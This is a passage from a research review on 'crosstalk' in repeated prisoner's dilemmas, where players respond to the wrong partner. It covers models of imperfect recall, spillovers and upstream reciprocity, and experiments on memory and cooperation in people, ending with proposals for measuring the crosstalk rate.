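This is the limit for crosstalk in a very large complete network, with ε in place of γ. At ε = 0.2, it falls from 0.80 to 0.75 in the high game and from 0.67 to 0.58 in the low game. In the simulations, imperfect recall slightly reduced cooperation between players with different partners, who cooperated little even with perfect recall.

When both games are with the same partner, a misplaced punishment still reaches the right person. Suppose Alice uses GTFT with q = 1/3 in both games, and Bob defects only in the low game. If her memory is accurate, he loses 2 on average in the next round. If she swaps the two games' outcomes in memory a fifth of the time, she sometimes punishes him in the high game instead, where he loses more, and his average loss rises to 2.27. If he defects only in the high game, the same errors reduce his average loss from 3.33 to 3.07. Alice can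 avoid the problem by responding the same way to a single defection in either game. Imperfect recall thus gives players another reason to link their games, and Rossetti and colleagues found that it supported cooperation between players who shared both games.

### Spillovers and narrow bracketing

A spillover affects a player's choice of move, not their memory. Alice remembers correctly that Bob defected and Charlie cooperated and intends to treat them differently, but she makes the same move in both games. In the model of Rossetti and colleagues, this happens with a fixed probability whenever the two intended moves differ, and she is then equally likely to cooperate in both or defect in both.

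When players had different partners in the two games, spillovers slightly reduced cooperation, since players could no longer respond to each partner as intended. When they had the same partner, spillovers could help or harm cooperation, depending on how common they were, and cooperation sometimes fell below the level among players with a single game. The extreme case, in which every player always makes the same move in both games, suggests why. The two games then amount to one game with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 2. Nobody can defect in only one game, so the threat of losing cooperation in both gives players no extra reason to cooperate.

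Narrow bracketing is a learning mistake in which a player who tries a new strategy in one game looks only at that game's payoff and ignores the effect on the other. Suppose Alice responds to a defection in the low game mostly by withdrawing cooperation in the high game. Bob tries defecting in the low game and sees that he saves 1 there, but does not connect this with his losses in the high game. Alice can deter Bob only if her punishment within each game is enough by itself, as it would have to be if the games were separate. Rossetti and colleagues found that narrow bracketing reduced cooperation in both games when players had the same partner. It made no visible difference when they had different partners, because those players hardly linked their games anyway.

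### Networks that only partly overlap

Most people share several activities with some of their acquaintances and only one with others. A multiplex network represents this with several layers of links among the same people, such as one for friendship and one for work. In *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, 100 players play the high game with their neighbours in one layer and the low game with their neighbours in another. A player can link the two games only with someone who is a neighbour in both layers.

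When the layers were identical and each player had only four neighbours, players hardly needed to link their games to sustain cooperation. Players who kept the games separate cooperated 94.8% of the time in the high game and 80.6% in the low game, because they imitated their neighbours and cooperators could form clusters. With more neighbours, cooperation in the low game declined unless players linked the games.

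The effect of linkage changed when the layers differed. With 20 neighbours per player in each layer, average cooperation first fell and then rose as the overlap between the layers increased. Linkage lowered cooperation overall unless the layers shared about 70% of their links. At intermediate levels of overlap, players became less likely to return cooperation, both to neighbours with whom they could link their games and to others. The learning rule may partly explain this, because players who imitate someone copy that person's strategies for both types of neighbour at once.

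Overlap was only 0.30 to 0.34 in the same study's two real networks, one of marriage and business ties among 16 Renaissance Florentine families and one of lunches and research collaborations among 61 members of a Danish computer science department. These networks are less regular than the simulated ones, so the 70% figure may not apply to them, but their low overlap suggests that the benefits of linkage shouldn't be taken for granted among real acquaintances.

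The multiplex study also included imperfect memory, which reverses a remembered move instead of swapping two. Swaps don't affect a player who responds to a single defection the same way whichever game it happened in. But a reversal can make a partner who cooperated in both games look like a defector, and a player who links the games will then defect in both. When only the high game had errors, players who kept the games separate still cooperated about 85% of the time in the low game, while cooperation there fell from 83% to 61% among players who linked them. Linkage did, however, slow the decline in the high game. When both games had errors, cooperation quickly disappeared above an error rate of about 0.3, with or without linkage.

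Other spillovers carry whole strategies from one setting to another. Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2017), in *Spillover modes in multiplex games*, placed players on a lattice, where they played a repeated game with their neighbours using TFT or ALLD. The same players also played a one-shot game with four people chosen at random. One-shot games favour defection, but experience from the repeated game could affect them in three ways:

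- **Neighbour imitation:** a player sees that a neighbour's strategy does well in one setting and copies it in the other.
- **Self-comparison:** a player compares their own payoffs in the two settings and may carry a strategy over from one to the other.
- **Context interference:** a player temporarily uses the strategy meant for the other setting.

Context interference is the closest to crosstalk, although the player confuses settings instead of partners. All three were most beneficial at an intermediate rate, provided that conditions in one setting favoured cooperation, but not overwhelmingly. A small amount of spillover brought cooperation from the repeated game into the one-shot game, while a large amount brought defection back. If few players cooperated in the repeated game at first, spillover reduced cooperation no matter how many cooperated in the one-shot game.

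Khoo and colleagues then let the three forms of spillover compete. Context interference usually won, because the mistakes it caused were temporary and players could still learn to cooperate with neighbours and defect against strangers. When spillovers came almost entirely from the repeated game, self-comparison could win instead. Players could change the form of spillover but not its rate, so the contest doesn't show whether they would have preferred no spillover.

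### Passing help on to a third person

Upstream reciprocity, in which people pass on the help or harm they have received, is crosstalk that they might choose. Boyd and Richerson analysed it in 1989, using a ring of N players in which each can help only the next. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, restates their argument. If everyone passes help on and each round is followed by another with probability w, each player earns b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A single defector saves the cost of helping and continues to receive help until the effect of the first refusal has travelled around the ring, which takes N − 1 rounds. The defector earns b(1 − w^(N−1))/(1 − w), so cooperation is an equilibrium if

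w^(N−1) > c/b.

With two players, this is the familiar condition for direct reciprocity. Larger rings need much longer games, as the table shows for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Players in the ring | Lowest w | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| **3** | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| **4** | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| **16** | 0.93 | 14 |
| **100** | 0.99 | 91 |

The probability w can also represent how reliably players pass help on. If each player forgets 5% of the time, the ring can have at most 22 members.

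Real social networks contain many triangles, which might return help to its source quickly. To test this, Masuda extended the model to networks in which players divide the help they receive among all their neighbours. When a neighbour gives less than usual, players cannot tell which one it was, so they give less to everyone. The equilibrium condition can be understood by following a unit of help that each recipient passes to a random neighbour. If T is the number of steps before the unit returns to the original giver, cooperation is an equilibrium when the average of w^(T−1) exceeds c/b for every player.

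In a complete network of 16 players with b = 3 and c = 1, this requires w to exceed 15/17, or about 0.88. The chance of a chain breaking must therefore be below 2/17, which is also the limit on how much players in such a group can forgive under pure upstream reciprocity in a game that almost never ends. Both limits come from how often a player's conduct fails to affect how others later treat them.

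Masuda found that triangles made cooperation only slightly easier to sustain. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, help takes N steps on average to return, however many triangles the network contains. Triangles bring some of it back sooner, but the rest then takes longer. Cooperation was harder to sustain in larger networks of every type except an artificial lattice that linked players only to those nearest them. It was hardest in networks where a few players had many neighbours and most had few. A player with few neighbours handles little of the help in circulation, so little of what that player gives returns. Once one player defected, others gained by defecting too, until nobody cooperated.

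Upstream reciprocity therefore seems to need other support. According to Masuda's summary of earlier work, Nowak and Roch (2007) found that it could lead to cooperation when combined with direct reciprocity or with a spatial structure that lets cooperators cluster. In the model by Reiter and colleagues, direct reciprocity can support it even in a well-mixed group, where players cannot cluster. The limit on γ in very large groups is 1 − c/b, so with b = 3 and c = 1, direct reciprocity is enough even when conditional cooperators respond to somebody else's conduct in up to two thirds of their moves.

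Upstream reciprocity can therefore persist in a well-mixed group as part of a mixture, at least against a single defector. But this model fixes the mixture, and selection may not preserve it if players can choose how much help to pass on, as they could in the simulations by Pal and colleagues.

Reputation can provide the support instead. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, started with a large, well-mixed population of defectors and players who pass help on to whoever they meet next. Both types therefore receive the same amount of help, but only the second bears the cost of helping. However large the benefit, defectors' payoffs are higher by that cost, and only mutation keeps the other type from disappearing.

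Dubey and Chakraborty then added players who help only those with a good reputation. These players refuse to help defectors but help those who have recently passed help on, which gives upstream reciprocity the advantage it lacks by itself. All three types could coexist, or the players who relied on reputation could take over, depending on how many of each type cooperated and had a good reputation.

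They also simulated finite populations on networks in which each linked pair met only once per generation on average, to exclude direct reciprocity. In populations of 150 where every generation completely replaced the last, upstream reciprocity was most common among players with few neighbours, peaking at three neighbours without reputation and four with it. With only two neighbours, players who passed help on struggled to form clusters, and with many neighbours they met too many defectors. Even at the peak, defectors dominated unless some players used reputation, although helpers in all of these simulations gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained.

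## What experiments with people show

Researchers who model repeated games have to assume how often players make a move they didn't intend, misread each other or respond to the wrong partner (crosstalk). Experiments can estimate some of these rates in people and test whether people handle mistakes as the models predict. Few researchers have designed experiments to study crosstalk, so most of the evidence about it is indirect.

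### Playing while memory is busy

*Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Milinski and Wedekind, 1998) tested how reciprocity is affected by working memory, the small store of information that people keep in mind while doing something else. Some students played the repeated game without interruption, while others played the card game Memory between rounds. Most students who played without interruption used strategies similar to WSLS, and the rest used strategies similar to GTFT. The card game increased the share using GTFT, which depends only on the partner's last move. Students who kept to the more complex strategies despite the card game did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory.

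The Memory game in that experiment had 32 cards, and students turned over two after each round. They had to hold many pictures in mind and keep replacing old information with new. Soutschek and Schubert (2015) separated these two demands in *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma*. In their first experiment, 19 volunteers played against a computer that copied their last move 80% of the time. Between rounds they saw a letter. In some blocks they had to respond to one particular letter, and in others to any letter that matched the one before it. Both tasks required keeping one letter in mind, but only the second required replacing it every round.

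When volunteers watched for a particular letter, they still cooperated more after the computer had cooperated than after it had defected. When they had to keep replacing the letter, their cooperation no longer depended on what the computer had done. In a second experiment, 15 other volunteers memorized either one digit or six before each block of rounds. They cooperated 74% of the time after cooperation and 54% after defection, and the number of digits made no detectable difference. With so few volunteers, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

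Players in these experiments had only one partner each, so they could not confuse one partner with another. Their lapses were failures to follow a single game, which are closer to perception errors than to crosstalk.

### Keeping track of many partners

In *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies*, Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues (2011) tested how well people remember the moves of several partners at once. They showed 216 people from Berlin universities a series of faces, each with a name and a move, such as "Ulrich cooperates". Participants tracked 5, 10 or 15 partners. Whenever a face came up again, they had to say what that partner had done last time. They earned 0.05 euros for a correct answer and then saw the partner's new move. A computer chose every move at random, so knowing a partner's general character did not help.

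Participants made errors in 9.5% of trials with 5 partners, 22.5% with 10 and 24.0% with 15. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Participants remembered cooperation and defection equally well. Their error rate stayed below 10% when they met the same partner twice in a row, but roughly doubled when they met one other partner in between.

These errors could come from forgetting or from confusing one partner with another. Because the moves are random, someone who forgets what Ulrich did and guesses will be wrong half the time, and so will someone who recalls another partner's move instead. The overall error rate therefore does not show which explanation is right.

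The effect of group size gives some support to the idea that people make errors because they mix up their partners' moves. In the curves that Stevens and colleagues fitted to their data, people with 5 partners made errors 10% of the time after four intervening partners, while people with 10 or 15 partners made them 19% of the time. Memory fading over the intervening meetings doesn't explain this difference, because the number of those meetings is the same. A larger group offers more moves to mix up. But participants also used memory tricks, such as memorizing only the defectors and inferring the rest, and these may work less well in a larger group.

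If all the errors came from confusion, they would imply a value for γ. Suppose that a player affected by crosstalk recalls the move of a randomly chosen partner. With k partners, the player recalls the wrong partner's move with probability γ(k − 1)/k, and half of these moves give the wrong answer. The error rate is then γ(k − 1)/(2k), which gives:

| Partners to track | Observed error rate | γ if every error is confusion |
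|---|---|---|
| **5** | 9.5% | 0.24 |
| **10** | 22.5% | 0.50 |
| **15** | 24.0% | 0.51 |

These values are upper limits for this task, since some of the errors were probably due to forgetting. If confusion accounts for a constant share of the errors, γ rises with the number of partners, at least from 5 to 10. That would be evidence against Reiter and colleagues' assumption that γ is the same for everyone.

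People may not need to remember every move if they can remember what type of player each partner is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, Volstorf, Rieskamp and Stevens (2011) had 126 participants play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of 20 computer partners. Depending on the condition, 20%, 50% or 80% of the partners always defected, and the rest played TFT. Volstorf and colleagues excluded 27 participants who had almost never cooperated with the TFT players and so had little chance to identify them.

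The remaining 99 participants learned to tell the partners apart. Their cooperation with TFT players rose from 41% in the first round to 71% in the tenth. About a week later, they still recognized 98% of the faces and cooperated with TFT players 73% of the time at the start of the second session. Experience over many rounds evidently left a more lasting impression than the single moves in the other experiment.

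Volstorf and colleagues also concluded that people remember whichever type is rarer, defectors or cooperators. This is hard to judge because their scoring method would produce the same pattern even if participants remembered every partner perfectly. For each type, they took the share of partners that a participant classified correctly and subtracted the share that guessing would give, based on how often the participant used that label. If someone remembers all 20 partners perfectly and four of them are defectors, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for defectors and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for cooperators. When the two types are equally common, both scores are 0.5. The effect may still be real, since Volstorf and colleagues cite earlier studies by Barclay and by Bell and colleagues that found it with other methods.

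### Does forgetting destroy cooperation?

Stevens and colleagues used their error rates to simulate an evolving population of 99 players. The population started with 11 players using each of nine strategies, including TFT, GTFT, contrite TFT, WSLS, Grim, ALLC and ALLD. Each player met 10 partners for 10 rounds and sometimes remembered the opposite of what a partner had done. Successful strategies left more copies until only one remained.

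Even a low error rate sharply reduced cooperation, and at the rates observed in people, only ALLD and Grim did well. When errors depended on the number of intervening partners, as they had for people with 10 or 15 partners in the experiment, ALLD took over in 83% of simulations and Grim in 17%. The simulated players cooperated in only 6.2% of their final interactions, compared with 12.8% at the lower error rates of people who had 5 partners.

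Stevens and colleagues conclude that people can't be using strategies like TFT, because they demand too much memory. However, their simulation treats each memory error as a reversal of the partner's move, so an error is equally likely whether cooperation is common or rare. If players instead mix up their partners, their errors would do less harm in a cooperative population. Suppose 97% of partners cooperated last time and a player recalls the wrong partner's move 45% of the time, which is enough to explain the error rate with 10 partners. The player then mistakes a cooperator for a defector in about 1.4% of cases. In the memory task, the same confusion produces errors in 22.5% of cases, because half of all moves there are defections.

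The outcome also depends on what other information forgetful players can use. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated players on networks who could also respond to a partner's conduct towards others. TFT usually took over when players had perfect recall, but when recall was flawed, strategies based on reputation could take over instead and sustain cooperation. In another simulation, summarized in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperation*, players who forgot a partner's last move relied on earlier rounds with that partner. Forgetting still reduced cooperation, but less in networks where players interacted mostly with a few partners.

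People may also know when their memory is unreliable and fall back on a habit. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024) analysed 83 people who played 180 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with up to five partners. Participants believed they were playing with other people in the session, but a computer controlled all the partners. Partners appeared in random order, new ones occasionally joined, and either side could sometimes end the relationship.

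Participants cooperated more as their groups grew. In the models Zajkowski and colleagues fitted, the best explanation was that people relied less on a partner's last move when they were unsure of it, and more on their own general willingness to cooperate. Forgetting would then have much the same effect as generosity. However, cooperation could also have made groups larger, because partners were more likely to leave people who had recently defected, and newcomers joined less often after two defections in a row.

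Researchers can also study memory by giving players a written record. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divided 368 students into groups of eight. The students played 150 rounds with anonymous partners chosen at random from their group. Before each move, they saw what they and their current partner had done in their most recent rounds together. This record covered zero to four rounds, depending on the condition.

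Without a record, cooperation eventually fell to about 10%. Students in this condition couldn't tell one partner from another, so they could respond only to how people in general had treated them, much as players do under complete crosstalk. A record of one round raised cooperation above 50% by the end. Over the last 70 rounds, cooperation was highest with a two-round record, at about 60%, and significantly lower with a four-round record. Ma and colleagues suggest that a longer record gives people more reason to trust a reliable partner but also shows them older defections, and that people react more strongly to defections than to cooperation.

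This experiment removes the need to remember but still gives each participant several partners. The large difference between having no record and having a record of one round suggests that knowing which partner did what matters more than having a long history. By contrast, longer memories generally helped in the simulations by Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues.

### Noise between two players

Errors also occur between two people who remember everything correctly. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied these implementation errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed a player's chosen move, and the partner could not tell whether a move was intended. The error rate was 1/8 in most conditions, each round was followed by another with probability 7/8, and the benefit of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to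 4 times its cost.

This range of benefits is useful because, with these errors and this chance of another round, even TFT makes cooperation worthwhile only if

b/c ≥ 1 / (7/8 × 3/4) ≈ 1.52.

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, reactive strategies narrowly fail to deter defection, while at 2 or more some of them succeed. Fudenberg and colleagues found that people cooperated substantially more in the conditions with cooperative equilibria, where cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones.

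Successful players tended to be lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after punishing a partner. GTFT players decide at random whether to forgive, whereas people seem to have waited for further evidence. A simple strategy of this kind is Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row.

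Errors this frequent make leniency valuable. Two TFT players who start by cooperating would cooperate in 64% of rounds on average. Two players using Tit-for-Two-Tats would cooperate in about 86%, close to the 87.5% that two players would reach if they always tried to cooperate. But a player who knows that the partner is using Tit-for-Two-Tats can defect every other round without provoking retaliation, except by accident.

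In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared perfect, public and private monitoring. People sustained cooperation in all three conditions. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient with noisy signals, public or private, than with perfect monitoring.

Cooperation did not collapse when signals were private, although the theory might suggest that it would. Leniency helps explain this, because a player who ignores the first bad signal does not have to work out whether the partner also saw one. But the experiment does not contradict Heller's instability proof, because a laboratory session gives people little time to discover and copy the strategies that would undermine cooperation.

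Both experiments show that people allow for mistakes without knowing whether a particular defection was deliberate. The same leniency would limit the spread of a defection that began in another game, because its victim would often not retaliate. Neither experiment can reveal crosstalk within a match, since each player has one partner at a time.

### Two games at once

Rossetti and colleagues tested their model of concurrent games with 316 students from the University of Exeter. Each student played for at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50% chance of leading to another. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 4 points in the high game or 3 in the low game. The students played in the same three arrangements as in the model, and their average cooperation rates over the first 20 rounds were:

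| Arrangement | High game | Low game |
|---|---|---|
| **One game** | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| **Two games, same partner** | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| **Two games, different partners** | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Students who played two games cooperated less in both, even when they played them with the same partner. The model had predicted that having the same partner in both games would increase cooperation.

Both differences in the high game are statistically significant. For the low game, Rossetti and colleagues write that only the result for the same partner is significant, but they probably named the wrong condition. The p-value is 0.056 for the same partner and 0.007 for different partners, and only the confidence interval for the same partner includes zero. Cooperation fell by a similar amount in both conditions, and the difference between them was not significant.

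Much of the gap was already present in the first round, before students had any behaviour to respond to. In the high game, 79% of students with one game cooperated in that round, compared with 64% of those who had two games with the same partner and 66% of those with different partners. In the low game, the figures were 67%, 49% and 55%. Not all of these differences are significant, but they are nearly as large as the differences over all 20 rounds. Crosstalk cannot explain them, because students had no memory of earlier rounds to carry over. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people see playing two games as different from playing one. For instance, students with two games might have felt freer to try defecting in one of them.

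Later rounds show whether students linked their games. The next table gives the estimated probability that a student cooperated after each combination of moves by the partner or partners. The high-game move comes first, so CD means the high-game partner cooperated and the low-game partner defected.

| Moves received | Same partner: high game | Same partner: low game | Different partners: high game | Different partners: low game |
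|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 90.5% | 87.7% | 85.8% | 81.6% |
| **CD** | 64.8% | 33.8% | 84.2% | 23.3% |
| **DC** | 38.7% | 44.5% | 30.0% | 72.3% |
| **DD** | 19.8% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.0% |

When people played both games with the same partner, a defection in the low game reduced cooperation in the high game from 90.5% to 64.8%. With different partners, it fell only from 85.8% to 84.2%. A defection in the high game also reduced cooperation in the low game, by 43 percentage points with the same partner and 9 points with different partners. People therefore linked the games mainly when they had the same partner in both, as the model had predicted.

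This linkage should have made cooperation more attractive. Suppose a student whose partner responds at these average rates has been cooperating in both games and now defects only in the low game. The student gains 2 points by defecting. If both games are with the same partner, the student then loses on average 4 × 0.257 points in the next round of the high game and 3 × 0.539 in the low game, or 2.6 points in total. If the low-game partner instead plays the high game with someone else, who continues to cooperate, the student loses only 3 × 0.583, or 1.7 points. Defecting in the low game therefore gains points overall only when the two games are with different partners, yet students cooperated in that game almost equally often in both conditions.

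These calculations probably overstate how strongly individuals respond. The estimates pool everyone's decisions, and habitual cooperators tend to receive more cooperation because their partners reciprocate. Cooperation received and cooperation given are therefore correlated even among people who never change their behaviour.

According to the supplement by Rossetti and colleagues, the software displayed the partners' previous decisions whenever students chose their next moves. The weak linkage between partners thus shows that people with accurate information mostly kept the two relationships apart. The experiment did not test whether they would confuse their partners when relying on memory.

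In a similar experiment by Laferrière and colleagues, which the supplement describes, people played two prisoner's dilemmas at once with either the same partner or two different ones. The games differed in how much a player gained by defecting on a cooperator and lost by cooperating with a defector. Average cooperation was again the same in both conditions. The experiment had no condition with a single game, so it could not show whether having two games lowered cooperation.

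Angelovski and colleagues found a more favourable effect in a different game. They arranged people in a circle, where each person played a two-player public goods game with each neighbour, deciding how much to contribute to a fund that benefited them both. When one game had a stronger incentive to contribute than the other, contributions were as high as when both had the strong incentive. People's contributions in their two games also rose and fell together.

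The results of Angelovski and colleagues look more like spillover than those of Rossetti and colleagues, since the better game seems to have raised contributions in the worse one. Correlated contributions alone do not establish crosstalk, because a generous person will contribute to both neighbours, and someone who wants to be consistent may do the same without confusing the two. Letting participants choose how much to contribute, rather than only whether to cooperate or defect, may also have affected the outcome.

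People in these experiments could not leave their partners. Hauk (1999), in *Multiple prisoner's dilemma games with(out) an outside option*, had people play several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at the same time and gave some of them the option not to play. Having this option increased cooperation. Experiments with fixed partners may therefore overstate how much concurrent games damage cooperation when people can leave.

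### Paying help and harm forward

Most experiments on upstream reciprocity use strangers who meet only once, which rules out direct reciprocity.

In *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, Tsvetkova and Macy (2014) describe an online experiment that varied how much help participants received from strangers and how much they saw others receive. Receiving help could make people more willing to help someone else. Observing help could have the opposite effect, especially on people who had received none, perhaps because they concluded that their own help was not needed. The crosstalk model fits the first result but does not account for the second, because its players respond only to what happens in their own games.

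In *Paying It Forward* (2014), Gray, Ward and Norton compared how people pass on good and bad treatment. In five experiments, participants received a greedy, equal or generous split of money or work from an anonymous person, then divided money or work with someone new. Those who had received an equal split passed on equal treatment, but people passed on greed more than generosity. Negative feelings explained the difference, and people became less likely to pass on greed after the researchers improved their mood.

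This is close to the case in which Bob takes out his anger at Charlie on Alice. It also conflicts with the model's assumption that cooperation and defection carry over equally often. Suppose that GTFT players with q = 1/3 sometimes carry a defection over to their next game but never carry over cooperation. In a very large complete network, the victim of a defection stores a D with probability 2/3. The victim then defects once against the offender and, with probability γ, once against the next person they meet. Each defection therefore causes an average of

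(1 − q)(1 + γ) = (2/3)(1 + γ)

further defections.

Without crosstalk, each defection causes an average of 2/3 further defections, so a single slip leads to 3 defections in total. At γ = 0.2 the average is 0.8, and the total rises to 5. At γ = 0.5 the average reaches 1, so each defection replaces itself on average. If players slip in 1% of their moves, they cooperate about 83% of the time at γ = 0.5. When cooperation and defection carry over equally, they cooperate 97.1% of the time at any γ.

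This is an extreme case, because people do pass on some generosity. It also assumes that a tendency observed among strangers would persist among people who know each other. But it shows that even a moderate bias towards passing on harm could make crosstalk damaging in a population with no permanent defectors.

Fowler and Christakis (2010) looked for longer chains in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks*. They reanalysed public goods experiments by Fehr and Gächter in which people played one-shot games with different strangers each time. When a person's group contributed more, that person contributed more to the next group, whose members then contributed more to later groups. Fowler and Christakis traced this influence through three steps from one person to another. They estimated that each extra unit contributed in the first round eventually led others to contribute about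 two more, tripling the total.

The interpretation is open to doubt, because someone who meets a generous group also learns that participants are more generous than expected. If this person prefers to contribute when others do, they could give more to the next group simply because they now expect more from strangers, without any wish to pass on a kindness. Under crosstalk, by contrast, a player treats one partner according to another's conduct even when the player has information about the present partner.

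Later evidence also raises questions about how far one person's behaviour influences others through a network. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Suri and Watts placed 24 people at a time on networks and added artificial players who contributed either everything or nothing. People responded to generous neighbours, but the effect did not spread beyond those directly linked to the artificial players. This was a more direct test than Fowler and Christakis's because the researchers controlled the behaviour whose effects they were tracing. It was not an exact replication, since participants kept the same neighbours throughout, unlike those in Fowler and Christakis's data.

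### Has anyone measured the crosstalk rate?

None of these experiments measured γ in people, and many other experiments on networks could not have. As Rossetti and colleagues explain, players in spatial prisoner's dilemmas usually have to make the same move towards all their neighbours.

The students who had two different partners allow a rough estimate of γ. In the high game, their probability of cooperating differed by about 60 percentage points on average depending on the last move of their partner in that game, and by about 6 points depending on their other partner's last move. In the low game, the differences were about 55 and 6 points. The other partner's move accounted for about 9% of the total response in each game. Since a player with two partners responds to the wrong partner's move in a fraction γ/2 of rounds, this corresponds to a γ of about 0.18.

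This estimate is not reliable. The other partner's influence was statistically weak in the high game and not significant in the low game. Some of it may come from habitual cooperators, who receive more cooperation from both partners. The reminders also removed most opportunities for confusion, so any remaining crosstalk was probably deliberate or due to mood. By contrast, the memory task of Stevens and colleagues gives upper limits on confusion, but participants did not have to decide how to treat anyone.

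To measure γ, researchers could have people play with several partners whose moves the researchers control. They could then test whether a person whose partner has just defected becomes less likely to cooperate with another partner who has always cooperated. Comparing people who see reminders with people who rely on memory would help separate confusion from paying forward. Varying the number of partners would show whether γ rises with that number. Comparing the effects of a defection and a kind act would show whether a single rate can describe both.
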